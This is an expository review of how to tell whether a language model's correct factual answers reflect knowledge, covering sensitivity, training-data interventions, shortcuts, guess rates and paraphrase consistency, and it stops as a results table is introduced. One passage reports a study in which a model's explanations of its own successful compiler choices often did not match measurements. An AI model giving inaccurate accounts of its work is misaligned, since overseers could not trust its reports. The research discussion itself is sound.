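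Sensitivity also doesn't guarantee knowledge. Suppose the always-Paris model says "Paris" because it learned to answer every question about capitals with the capital its training text mentioned most often, not because it was hard-wired. If Lyon were the capital of France, Lyon might well be the capital mentioned most often, and the model would then give the right answer about France. It could pass the sensitivity test for France while still giving the same answer for Peru.

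### Changing the text and training again

The most direct test of the later links is to change the training text and repeat the training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a procedure for this:

1. Choose facts that the model gets right at some point in training.
2. Find the documents in the preceding batch of training text that seem to support them, for example those that mention both France and Paris.
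3. Edit or replace those documents.
4. Return to the saved weights from before that batch, train on the altered text, and compare the two models.

The researchers found a real link between facts and documents, but current methods of finding relevant documents did not fully explain what the models could do. A search for documents that mention both France and Paris picks up many that don't say Paris is the capital, and may miss some that do. The model may also have already learned the fact from earlier batches, which the researchers left unchanged.

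Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from text in one language only. They took a model that had already trained on English, with 572 million weights, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They made several versions of the Persian text, using 500 facts such as Albert Einstein's place of death:

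- One version left out every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Einstein and Princeton. This removed 0.6 percent of the tokens.
- A stricter version left out every sentence that mentioned the subject at all.
- Another replaced those sentences with neutral ones that kept the name, so the model still saw "Einstein" in Persian but learned nothing about him.
- A control version left out a similar amount of text to the strict version, at random, but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer.

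For each fact, the model had to give the correct answer a higher probability than four wrong ones. Under the strictest removal, it failed in Persian on a large majority of the facts it had learned in English. Removing only the sentences with both names did not eliminate the signal. When Oji and colleagues picked the wrong answers at random rather than for plausibility, the model appeared to know many more facts, because it could use shallow cues such as the association between Persian names and Iranian cities.

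This is good evidence that the model's correct answers in Persian depended on Persian text. It's less direct evidence of sensitivity, because if Einstein had died somewhere else, the text would have named that place instead of omitting him. It also shows a failure of adherence, since the facts were still true and were in the English text, but the model usually couldn't produce them in Persian. The model is tiny by current standards, and larger models may transfer more knowledge between languages.

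A closer test of sensitivity would be to change 1603 to 1604 throughout the training text, train a new model and ask it the same question. Even that would test only whether the model's answer depends on the text. No experiment on a model can show whether historians would have recorded a different date correctly.

### Facts that change on their own

Some facts change over time without anyone editing the text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoBERT, a series of models each trained only on text from before a certain year. The models correctly named most US presidents elected before their cutoffs, but none named a first-term president elected after its cutoff.

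*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gives similar results for older models. Each prompt listed three consecutive presidents with the years they took office, and the model had to name the next one. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, named the correct president for all four elections before its cutoff. For 2020 and 2024, it answered "James A." and "James Mattis".

ChronoBERT did get one later election right when a version trained on text up to 2020 named Donald Trump as the winner in 2024. The researchers attributed this to a tendency to favour recent or famous presidents. The model would have given the same answer if Kamala Harris had won, so the answer was true but insensitive. If the model had given it ten times out of ten, the fact would have counted as "known" under every threshold rule.

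These tests covered only a few elections per model. Each prompt specified the election, so the tests show what happens when the text about a fact is missing, not when that text is different.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) comes closer to testing a single fact that changes. The researchers inferred the current year implied by each model from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training text. It was 2019 or 2020 for several models trained on text up to September 2020, and 2022 for one trained on text up to early 2023. The implied year therefore changes with the date of the training text, but it stays fixed after training ends while the real year changes.

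### Why changing the prompt tests something else

It would be much easier to write "Elizabeth I died in 1604" in the prompt and see whether the answer changes, but this wouldn't show what the model would have learned if she had really died in 1604, because it changes neither the world nor the training text. A model that answers 1604 may just be repeating the prompt, and one that still answers 1603 may have good evidence that the prompt is wrong.

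A model can know a fact well and still follow a premise that contradicts it. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) found that models with stronger knowledge of a fact also more strongly followed a hypothetical premise that contradicted it. Those models were of GPT-3's generation, but newer work also finds a difference between stating a false fact in the prompt and training the model on it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to treat false facts in its prompt like facts learned in pretraining. In some tests, this worked almost as well as training the model on each false fact separately, but in others it fell short.

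Editing the prompt is a sensible test when the model gets the information from the prompt. If a model looks up today's exchange rate, for example, it reads the rate from a web page that is added to the prompt, then answers. A different rate would also reach the model through the prompt, so the weights can stay fixed during the test.

### Objections to sensitivity

The most famous objection is that sensitivity breaks *closure*, the principle that people can extend their knowledge by deduction. A model might track the fact that Elizabeth died in 1603. This fact implies that nobody forged all the records to hide her death in 1602. But if someone had, the training text and the model's answers would have been the same, so the model doesn't track the absence of a forgery. On the sensitivity account, the model would then know the date without knowing something that obviously follows from it.

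Nozick accepted this kind of result. He held that he could know he was sitting in Jerusalem without knowing that he wasn't floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri, with someone stimulating his brain. Many philosophers think a theory of knowledge shouldn't have this result. Roush avoids it by allowing that someone who knows p and knows that p implies q can also know q by inferring it. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* follows Dretske in requiring the reasons for a belief to be sensitive, but it defends closure.

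The dispute has little bearing on simple factual questions, because quiz questions are about when Elizabeth died, not whether someone forged the records. The model probably also tracks more ordinary consequences, such as her being dead by 1610, because if she had still been alive then, people would have written about her.

A related problem matters when one answer contains several facts. McBride discusses an argument by John Hawthorne that a headache is a conclusive reason for the claim "I have a headache and I am not a brain in a vat". The easiest way for that claim to be false is for the headache to be absent. Similarly, a model might be asked who won a close election and whether Edison was afraid of the dark. The easiest way for the combined answer to be false is for the election to have gone the other way, and then the training text and the model's answer would have been different too.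 The whole answer could then pass a sensitivity test even though the second part doesn't track whether Edison was afraid of the dark. McBride proposes testing each part separately, and graders could do the same.

In the version of Saul Kripke's barn objection that Adams and Clarke discuss in *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, Peg is looking at a real red barn in a place where people can fake barns of any colour except red. If there were no red barn, she would not believe there was one. But if there were no barn at all, there might be a white fake, and she would believe it was a barn. Sensitivity therefore seems to imply that she knows there is a red barn but not that there is a barn.

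Adams and Clarke reply that Peg's method is to respond to the look of a red barn. Responding to a white fake would be a different method, so the fake doesn't count against her. The same problem could arise for a model that learned from one reliable source that a town had a royal charter, while forged charters of other kinds were common. The reply seems reasonable there too, since the same source supports both "a royal charter" and "a charter". But the method must not be defined so narrowly that the source could never have been different, or nothing would be sensitive. Most simple questions have no such pattern of fakes, so this problem rarely affects them.

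Ernest Sosa's objection is much more relevant. In *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited*, Melchior (2021) retells Sosa's example of Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and believes that it is now in the basement. He surely knows this, but if the bag had snagged on the way down, he would still have believed it was in the basement.

Elizabeth's death doesn't raise this problem, because people wrote about it after it happened. But many simple questions are about the present. Suppose a model's training text ends in June, and in September someone asks it for the capital of France. If France had moved its capital in August, the model would still say "Paris". It seems absurd to conclude that the model stopped knowing the capital in June.

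Kelly Becker would reply that Ernie knows only that the bag is probably in the basement. Similarly, one could say the model knows only that Paris was the capital in June and very probably still is. That reply is reasonable for a prime minister, who might well resign over the summer, but it seems too cautious for Paris.

Kevin Wallbridge argues that Ernie's belief is sensitive after all. He says a snag is so unlikely that, when we imagine the bag not being in the basement, we should suppose something earlier was different, such as Ernie not dropping it. Similarly, if Paris were not the capital today, the most natural explanation might be that France had chosen another city long ago. The training text would then have been different, and so would the model's answer, which would make the answer sensitive.

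Melchior replies that this doesn't work for every case. Carl has seen many black ravens and infers that the next one is black. If it weren't, it would most likely be a rare albino, and Carl would still have seen all the others and drawn the same conclusion. His belief is therefore insensitive even if we let the past differ. Other inferences based on equally good evidence produce sensitive beliefs, so sensitivity doesn't give a consistent account of this kind of knowledge.

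When an answer about the present fails the sensitivity test, it therefore seems better to check how easily the fact could have changed since training than to conclude that the model doesn't know it. An old answer is usually fine for a country's capital but not for an exchange rate. The objection to requiring sensitivity is much weaker for settled facts about the past, and an answer that would have been the same whatever had happened is unlikely to be knowledge.

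## Correct answers that come from guessing or shortcuts

A language model that correctly completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the author of the Pippi Longstocking books was born. But her name looks Swedish, so a model that had no information about her could give the same answer. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) uses this example to argue that researchers too often treat every correct answer as a recalled fact.

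### Three kinds of luck

In a *lucky draw*, the model has no stable answer and sampling happens to produce the right one. Resampling exposes this quickly because most other draws will be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large model from late 2024, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. In three tries, it gave three different dates, all wrong. If one had been right, the other two would still have shown that it was a guess.

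A *fitting shortcut* is a rule that the model applies to many questions and that happens to give the right answer to the one being tested. The model that always answers "Paris" is an extreme case. A more realistic model, asked where someone was born, might name whichever country the person's name suggests. It would say every time that Lindgren was born in Sweden, so resampling could not distinguish it from a model that had learned the fact.

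Luck can also come from the training text. Suppose a careless website gives a village church the date of the one in the next village, and both churches happen to date from 1841. A model that learns from this page will give the right year every time. Fierro and colleagues retell a similar case from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. A judge conscientiously convicts a man on fabricated evidence, but someone has secretly put the real killer in his place, so the judge sentences the right person. Resampling can't reveal that the website was right by accident, because the model learned the page correctly and repeats it reliably, so someone would have to check the source.

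### Where shortcuts come from

Training adjusts a model to predict text, and shortcuts often predict text well. The simplest shortcut is to favour a common answer. If the training text mentions more people from the United States than from anywhere else, "United States" is a good guess for anyone's country of birth.

Names provide more specific cues. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) reports that Poerner and colleagues attributed some of language models' early success at recalling facts to names that made the answer easy to guess. The wording of a prompt can also favour an answer, whoever the prompt is about. A model might complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" only because "London" often follows "was born in".

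Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how common answers affect the score of BERT-large, a 2018 model that fills in blanks. The model scored 30.36 percent on LAMA, a widely used set of facts in which some answers are much more common than others. On WIKI-UNI, a set they built so that each answer to a given type of question is equally common, it scored 16.47 percent. When they hid the subject of each sentence, they found that the remaining template largely determined which answers the model favoured.

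Common answers probably explain much of the difference between the two scores, but perhaps not all of it. Making the answers equally common also adds more answers that are rare, and BERT's training text presumably contained less about those.

Saynova and colleagues tried to separate recall from guessing for individual answers. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, completes correctly, and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. The model might have relied on a shortcut for 510 of them, based on the template in 335 cases, the name in 155 and both in 20. Only 478 looked like exact recall. In another check, they found about 365 facts whose subjects had so few Wikipedia readers that the model had probably not memorised those facts.

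They then built new test sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models from 2023, with several wordings of each prompt:

- **Guesswork**: the subject is real but little known, and the answer is among the model's top three under only one wording.
- **Heuristics**: the subject is invented, so there is nothing to recall, but the same answer is in the top three under at least five wordings and a filter detects one shortcut that could explain it.
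- **Exact recall**: the subject is well known, the answer is correct and in the top three under at least five wordings, and no filter detects a shortcut.

GPT-2 XL seemed to guess from the names of invented subjects. It identified Hirashima Hideyoshi as a citizen of Japan and completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".

To test whether the model worked differently in each case, the researchers corrupted its internal representation of the subject, then restored the original values one location at a time and checked which restorations brought back the answer. The middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most for exact recall, and the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesswork. No single location was decisive for heuristics. A small classifier used these patterns to identify which of four types an answer belonged to, and it was right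 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The fourth type was ordinary text that states no fact. This is good evidence that these models produce recalled and guessed answers differently, even when the output is the same.

The filters miss some shortcuts, as Saynova and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that none of the filters explained. Some were fairly easy to explain, such as when the model connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy. One of the paper's examples of exact recall is that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, but Ong is a common surname there, so the model could have guessed this from the name too.

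### Shortcuts in newer models

Current models still take shortcuts, but they have much less need to guess about well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested GPT-5 and three other recent models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They drew ten answers to each question and counted how often the most common one appeared. They also measured how closely the things named in the question and in that answer were associated, by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. The stronger the association, the more consistently the models repeated their answer, and the harder it was to detect wrong answers from the models' confidence.

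In one case, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong answer as with the right one. The same shortcut would have given a correct answer to a question about someone the Association for Computing Machinery did elect.

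Association is only a rough sign of a shortcut, since two names often appear together because a fact connects them. Wang and colleagues had more control in a second experiment, where they trained small models on text about invented people. A person's surname determined a detail such as their birth city with a set probability, and otherwise the detail was random. When that probability was 0.9, most methods for detecting made-up answers worked much worse than when it was zero. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also said it less often at the higher probability.

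When ρ is 0.9, anyone who knew which city went with each surname could guess a stranger's birth city correctly at least 90 percent of the time. A model that did this would look reliable across the population without having learned anything about most of the people in it.

Names don't always have such a clear effect. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) asked for facts indirectly, through a context that contained either invented names or common real names from five languages, and found that the names had mixed, unsystematic effects. But the study tested whether names affect the recall of a fact, not whether a model guesses from a name when it has no fact to recall.

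### How much a score proves

How strongly a correct answer suggests knowledge depends on the *guess rate*, the chance that a model with no information about the fact would answer correctly. For a random guess among m options, the guess rate is 1/m. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which tests whether models can predict students' answers to maths problems, reports an average guess rate of 41.3 percent for its multiple-choice problems, many of which have only two options. The rate was 2.9 percent for problems where students could select any combination of options.

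Even a model with a low guess rate is likely to give at least one correct answer if researchers draw enough samples. With a guess rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one correct answer in SliCK's 160 samples is about 80 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.80). A model that knows the fact would almost always give at least one correct answer too, so this result is only about 1.25 times as likely when the model knows the fact as when it is guessing.

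This calculation assumes that the model's guesses vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose instead that the model always gives the same answer to every question of a certain type, and that this answer is correct for 1 percent of them. The average guess rate is still 1 percent, but the model now scores zero on 99 percent of the questions and 160 out of 160 on the others, which is enough to pass even the strictest threshold rule.

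Bayes' rule shows how much a given score should change our minds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of the score if informed / chance of the score if guessing)

Suppose an informed model answers correctly 70 percent of the time. Its chance of getting exactly seven answers out of ten right is 26.7 percent. On a two-option question, a model that guesses at random has an 11.7 percent chance of the same score, so the score is only 2.3 times as likely from an informed model as from a guessing one. If the question asks for the day and month of someone's birth, a random guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and the chance of guessing correctly seven times out of ten is roughly 1 in 7 quadrillion.

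The table adds a model with a favourite answer, which it gives seven times in ten whatever the right answer is.

| Question and alternative explanation | How many times likelier the score is if the model is informed | Chance that it is informed, if we started at 50% | If we started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, scattered guesses | 2.3 | 69% | 20% |
| Two options, a favourite answer | 1.9 | 66% | 18% |
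| Birth date, scattered guesses | about 2 quadrillion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Birth date, a favourite answer | 365 | 99.7% | 98% |

Seven correct answers out of ten is therefore weak evidence on a two-option question and very strong evidence on a birth date, even if the model guesses one date more often than others. But a birthplace can be much easier to guess than a birth date. If 90 percent of people with Swedish-looking names were born in Sweden, a model that had learned where Lindgren was born would be only about 1.1 times as likely to get ten out of ten as a model that guessed from her name.

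### Correcting for guesses

The oldest correction comes from school exams. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests of language models, cites a 1988 paper on it by Robert Frary. *Formula scoring* subtracts W/(m − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and m is the number of options. A student with 70 right and 30 wrong on a two-option test therefore scores 40. The equivalent for sampled accuracy, with a guess rate of g, is

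corrected accuracy = (k/n − g) / (1 − g)

Seven out of ten becomes 0.40 on a two-option question and stays at 0.70 for a birth date.

This correction works reasonably well for averages over many questions if the model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer. If it favors a wrong option, it may do worse than chance. On a single question, the correction doesn't remove the effect of a stable shortcut. A model that always answers "Paris" keeps its perfect score on the capital of France, because ten correct answers out of ten still give a corrected score of 1 for any guess rate below 1.

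*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) instead tries the same question with other subjects. Part of its score is the probability of the answer for the actual subject divided by the average probability of that answer for the other subjects. The always-Paris model gives "Paris" a probability of 1 for every country, so its ratio for France is 1 and it gets no credit for that answer.

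The result depends on which subjects we use for comparison. Suppose a model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.9 for Lindgren, 0.02 for an average person and 0.85 for an average person with a Swedish-looking name. The ratio is 45 if we compare her with people in general but only about 1.06 if we compare her with people with Swedish-looking names. The second comparison is fairer, but a researcher would only know to choose it if they already suspected that the model was guessing from the name.

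Researchers can also choose questions that are hard to guess. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 41 models could combine two facts without writing out the step in between. For example, a model had to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct answer, "United States", is also an easy guess for a question about an American actor.

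The researchers avoided types of question with few possible answers, such as those about a person's blood type, and left out any question whose subject and answer appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. Then they removed the informative part of each remaining question, asking, for example, only about "the year the person was born". If a model still gave the right answer, they discarded the question for that model. Average scores were about a third of those on a similar test without these precautions.

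The models are from 2024, so the difference may be larger or smaller in newer models. But the experiment shows how much shortcuts can inflate a score, at least when a question combines two facts.

If a model still answers correctly after the informative part of a question is removed, it could have guessed the answer to the full question, but it may also know the fact. For example, a model might complete "The capital of the country is" with "Paris" and also have learned that Paris is the capital of France. Discarding the question would then discard a fact that the model knows. This is reasonable when computing a benchmark average, but it could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the model knows a particular fact.

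A more direct test is to ask nearly identical questions for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has a Japanese surname but was born in Chicago, so a model that infers country of birth only from surnames would wrongly answer Japan. Similarly, a model that always names a country's largest city would fail when asked for the capital of Australia.

If a model gets such exceptions right, it isn't using the shortcut for them, but it might still use it in other cases. Fukuyama is famous, so the model may have learned his birthplace but still guess the birthplaces of less famous people. The best exceptions are therefore about as well known as the subject being tested.

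### Success through competence

The philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of knowledge explains why guesses and shortcuts matter even when they give the right answer. He compares belief to archery. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it hits the target because of that skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but a gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the arrow hit the target thanks to the wind.

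Sosa counts a belief as knowledge when it is apt, meaning that it is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa (2015) calls this basic kind animal knowledge and distinguishes it from reflective knowledge, which also requires the believer to have some view of their own reliability.

A lucky draw from a hundred equally probable answers is accurate but not apt. The model that always answers "Paris" gets France right but has no competence at naming capitals. The church date is like the arrow in the wind. The model learned its text well, but its answer was right only because the two churches happen to date from the same year. In each case, Sosa's account matches what most people would expect.

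Someone who guesses well is a harder case. Sosa discusses an eye exam in which a person keeps reading out letters after they become too small to read with confidence. The person thinks they are guessing but keeps getting the letters right. Sosa accepts that the answers are right because of the person's competence, but denies that they are judgements, because someone who makes a judgement aims to be right through competence, not just to be right.

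Others dispute this way of separating guesses from judgements. Carter (2018), in *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, argues that Sosa is wrong about guessing and its connection to knowledge. *A simpler model of judgment* argues that judgement aims only at being correct, and that we can distinguish judgement from guessing without the extra aim.

When researchers use a prompt that requires an answer, a language model has to respond whether or not it has good information. High accuracy across sampled answers may then reflect real competence, but it doesn't show whether the model would have answered if it could have declined.

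### Whether an educated guess can be knowledge

A model can work out an answer it never learned directly. Suppose it has learned that James succeeded Elizabeth as soon as she died, and that he became king of England in 1603. If it infers that she died in 1603, it seems to know the year as well as if it had read it. The inference tracks the truth, because James would have become king in 1604 if she had died that year.

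Inferring that Lindgren was born in Sweden from her name is different, because she could have had the same name if her parents had been living in Norway when she was born. Such an answer could arguably still count as knowledge if the cue is reliable enough. A doctor can know what is wrong with a patient from typical symptoms, and Ernie knows that his rubbish is in the basement because rubbish nearly always falls down the chute. Recognising where a name comes from is a competence, so the answer might be apt on Sosa's account.

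Wang and colleagues also give a reason not to treat every such pattern as a defect. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that a learner that generalises well must pick up correlations like the one between surnames and cities. A learner that only memorised its examples would avoid confident mistakes about unfamiliar people, but it would be useless for anything outside those examples.

The case against counting the guess as knowledge is that the name is evidence about people with similar names, not about Lindgren in particular. The guess resembles the belief that a lottery ticket has lost, which can be very probable without being knowledge. In the formal theory of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent is in a position to know the answer only if its observations would rule out every alternative, given a correct model of the world. If the right answer is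 just the most probable one, the agent is only in a position to guess it.

That definition is too strict for ordinary knowledge, since a doctor's observations rarely rule out every alternative. A better test seems to be how closely the cue is tied to the particular fact. By that test, a model that answers from Lindgren's name alone doesn't know where she was born, although it may know that she was probably born in Sweden.

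It is not always clear whether an answer comes from a shortcut or from good evidence. Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions in which a name gives away a location, such as where the University of Washington is. That makes sense for their experiment, but most people would accept the name as a good reason to think the university is in the United States. Such names can still be ambiguous, since there is a University of Georgia in the American state and another in the country.

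Fierro and colleagues discuss definitions of knowledge that exclude guesses for different reasons. Crispin Sartwell, who defines knowledge as true belief, says that a lucky guess is not a belief. If knowledge requires justification, a guess fails because nothing justifies it. Sartwell's argument excludes a lucky draw if belief means high confidence, since the model gave the answer a low probability. But shortcuts can still pass this test, because a model can be very confident in an answer based only on a name.

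### Correct actions with wrong explanations

If success has to come from competence, a model's wrong explanation of its correct answer might seem to be a sign of luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) makes this kind of argument about actions. A language model tried to make programs run faster by choosing from 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into a form a processor can run. It also explained why each choice should help. The choices improved performance 72 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of the explanations matched the measurements.

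In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted that a change would help the processor find more of its data in the cache, a small, fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the share of failed cache look-ups barely changed. Chacón Sartori concludes that such successes are lucky and, in Sosa's terms, accurate without being apt.

The measurements don't establish that. Chacón Sartori also suggests that the actions succeed because the model has learned genuine heuristics from its training text, and elsewhere calls the pattern "competent confabulation". If the heuristics work because they reflect how programs really behave, the model's success comes from competence, and only its explanation is wrong. People are often in the same position, as when a cook reliably makes better bread by resting the dough but is wrong about why resting helps.

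The two percentages also imply that a successful action came with an explanation counted as wrong in at least 31 percent and at most 59 percent of cases. Some of those explanations may have been right, since Chacón Sartori notes that a real effect can be too small for the measurements to detect.

A guess rate would be more informative. If choosing an instruction at random sped up these programs 70 percent of the time, a 72 percent success rate would show almost no competence. If random choices helped only 20 percent of the time, luck would be a poor explanation for that result. Researchers could also include programs that the usual heuristics slow down, to see whether the model's choices change.

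In a second experiment, the model adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. This time 90 percent of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60 percent of its actions helped, so a correct explanation doesn't guarantee a successful action either. Likewise, a model that gives 1603 and cites a book that doesn't exist may still have learned the date from good sources. The invented book is a reason to distrust the model's account of its source, but doesn't by itself show that the date was a guess.

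## Correct under one wording and wrong under another

A model that seems to have learned a fact can still give a wrong answer when someone rewords the question. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg".

This is *paraphrase fragility*. Since every resample uses the same wording, a researcher who happened to choose the first sentence could draw a thousand answers and conclude that the model knows the capital, even though a thousand answers to the second could have led to the opposite conclusion.

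### Why the wording matters

A person who understands both sentences notices that they ask for the same thing, but a language model isn't guaranteed to give the same answer to both. The model computes its scores from the exact tokens in the prompt, so a new wording changes the numbers throughout the calculation and can change the most probable answer.

A wording can also favour certain answers. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with "Madagascar", perhaps because people often write that a plant or animal is native to Madagascar.

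Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, suggest that different wordings may also trigger different ways of retrieving a stored fact, some of which fail, but they didn't test this. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's internal states grouped mainly by the wording of the sentence and much less by its subject. But for most versions of the model, the strength of this grouping had almost no correlation with how consistently the model answered, so the grouping doesn't explain the inconsistency.

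### Separating draws from wordings

Let pₓ be the chance of a correct answer under wording x, and let p̄ be the average of pₓ over a set of wordings. Suppose someone picks a wording at random, draws one answer and scores it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of that score has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₓ(1 − pₓ) + variance of pₓ

Part of the variance in whether a model answers correctly comes from the random draws, and the rest comes from the wordings. Two models could each answer correctly 70 percent of the time across ten wordings. One has a 0.7 chance of being right under every wording, so all of its variance comes from the draws. The other is always right under seven wordings and always wrong under three, so all of its variance comes from the wordings.

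If researchers sampled ten answers to a single wording, the first model would get about seven right, and the second would get either all ten or none. If they sampled one answer to each of the ten wordings, both models would get about seven right. To tell the two models apart, researchers need several wordings and several answers to each.

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual questions and maths problems, using greedy decoding to isolate the effect of wording. Another model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks discarded any that changed the meaning or stayed too close to the original.

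GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered 38.3 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 37.4 percent on average across all wordings. But it answered only 25.0 percent correctly under every wording, so it failed on at least one paraphrase of about a third of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

The average hid these failures because gains and losses cancelled out. On about 4 percent of all questions, GPT-4.1 was right under the original wording, but its most common result across wordings was not a correct answer. The reverse happened on about another 4 percent.

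Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the largest Qwen 3 model in the study answered 44 percent of the questions correctly under every wording without reasoning and 70 percent with it. More training data also seems to help. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), it made small models more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases on reasoning tasks.

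### Whether agreement across wordings rules out luck

Elazar and colleagues were among the first to systematically measure paraphrase fragility. They collected 328 sentence templates for 38 types of fact, about nine wordings per type. Models filled in the blank in each template from a list of possible answers. BERT-large got 48.1 percent of the facts right under the standard wording, 65.7 percent under at least one wording and 29.5 percent under all of them.

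Their results also show that a model can answer consistently and still be wrong most of the time. A baseline that always gave the most common answer to each type of question was perfectly consistent but only 23.1 percent accurate. When the researchers trained the smaller BERT-base to give matching answers across wordings, without continuing its usual training on filling in blanks, agreement between pairs of wordings rose from 58 to 81 percent, but accuracy fell from 46 to 17 percent.

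In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) nevertheless argue that perfect agreement is enough to rule out luck. They chose 128 people from Wikipedia's lists for Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia, and asked models for each person's date of birth. They combined five small changes to the prompt, such as swapping "exact" and "precise" or leaving the first letter in lower case, to make 2⁵ = 32 versions. The temperature was at or near zero, so differences between answers came almost entirely from the prompts.

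In 2023, GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4 percent of the time. When all 32 of its answers agreed, they were right 90.8 percent of the time. Falcon-7B is a much smaller model, and its answers agreed perfectly for 20 people but were right for only one of them.

Jacomy and Borra conclude that GPT-4 knows when Steve Jobs was born, because it gave the correct date, 24 February 1955, under all 32 prompts. Their rule requires an answer to be true as well as consistent, so consistent wrong answers don't directly refute it. But 19 of Falcon's 20 perfectly consistent answers were wrong, so consistency is hardly a sign of knowledge, at least for Falcon. The rule still implies that Falcon knows the one date it got right.

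Falcon may still have learned that one date. If birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years, a random guess would be right about once in 29,000 tries, and 20 guesses would include a correct one less than 0.1 percent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but only because a full date is so hard to guess, and a single correct answer would have been nearly as convincing as 32.

When a question is easy to guess, perfect agreement across prompts doesn't rule out luck. The model that always answers "Paris" would be right about France under all 32 prompts.

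Jacomy and Borra also say that if a model is inconsistent, its correct answers are luck. Taken literally, this is too strict. If a model gave Jobs's birthday correctly under 31 prompts and was a day off under the last, it would be odd to call the 31 correct answers luck.

Newer work supports the weaker claim that agreement is evidence of a correct answer. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested 16 models on six benchmarks and compared agreement between resamples, between paraphrases, and between answers with and without a neutral sentence added before the question. For example, they preceded a question about a singer's 2019 EP with a remark that artists might release an EP in any year.

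They measured how well each kind of agreement separated correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On SimpleQA, agreement across resamples scored 0.79, across paraphrases 0.77, and across the added sentences 0.82. Paraphrases did slightly worse than resamples on all six benchmarks, possibly because some paraphrases changed the meaning of the question.

Switching from resamples to paraphrases therefore does little to help predict whether an answer is right. But researchers who label facts as known already have the answer key. They need paraphrases to find out whether the model still answers correctly when the question is reworded.

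### Facts that models have stored but can't recall

The models Jacomy and Borra tested all date from 2023 or earlier. Calderon and colleagues ran a much larger test on 13 newer models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using a set of 2,150 facts called WikiProfile. Each fact links two things mentioned in a Wikipedia article, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and Bobby Paterson, the bassist who helped form it.

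The researchers first checked whether a model could reproduce the fact in a setting close to its training text. They gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. If it passed either test, they counted the fact as *encoded*.

Next they asked the model four questions without showing it the article. Two asked who the bassist was, one in words close to the article's and one more conversationally. The other two reversed the question, asking which band Paterson had formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again. They counted the fact as *known* only if the model answered all four correctly.

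Each test used eight answers drawn at temperature 1. A grading model marked them, and the score left out any that were too vague to mark as right or wrong:

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The model passed a question if g was above a threshold τ of 0.5, which takes at least five correct answers when the grader can mark all eight. The model answered the four questions both with and without reasoning first. The encoding tests never allowed reasoning, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it hadn't stored.

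The table gives the results for four of the models, as percentages of all the facts.

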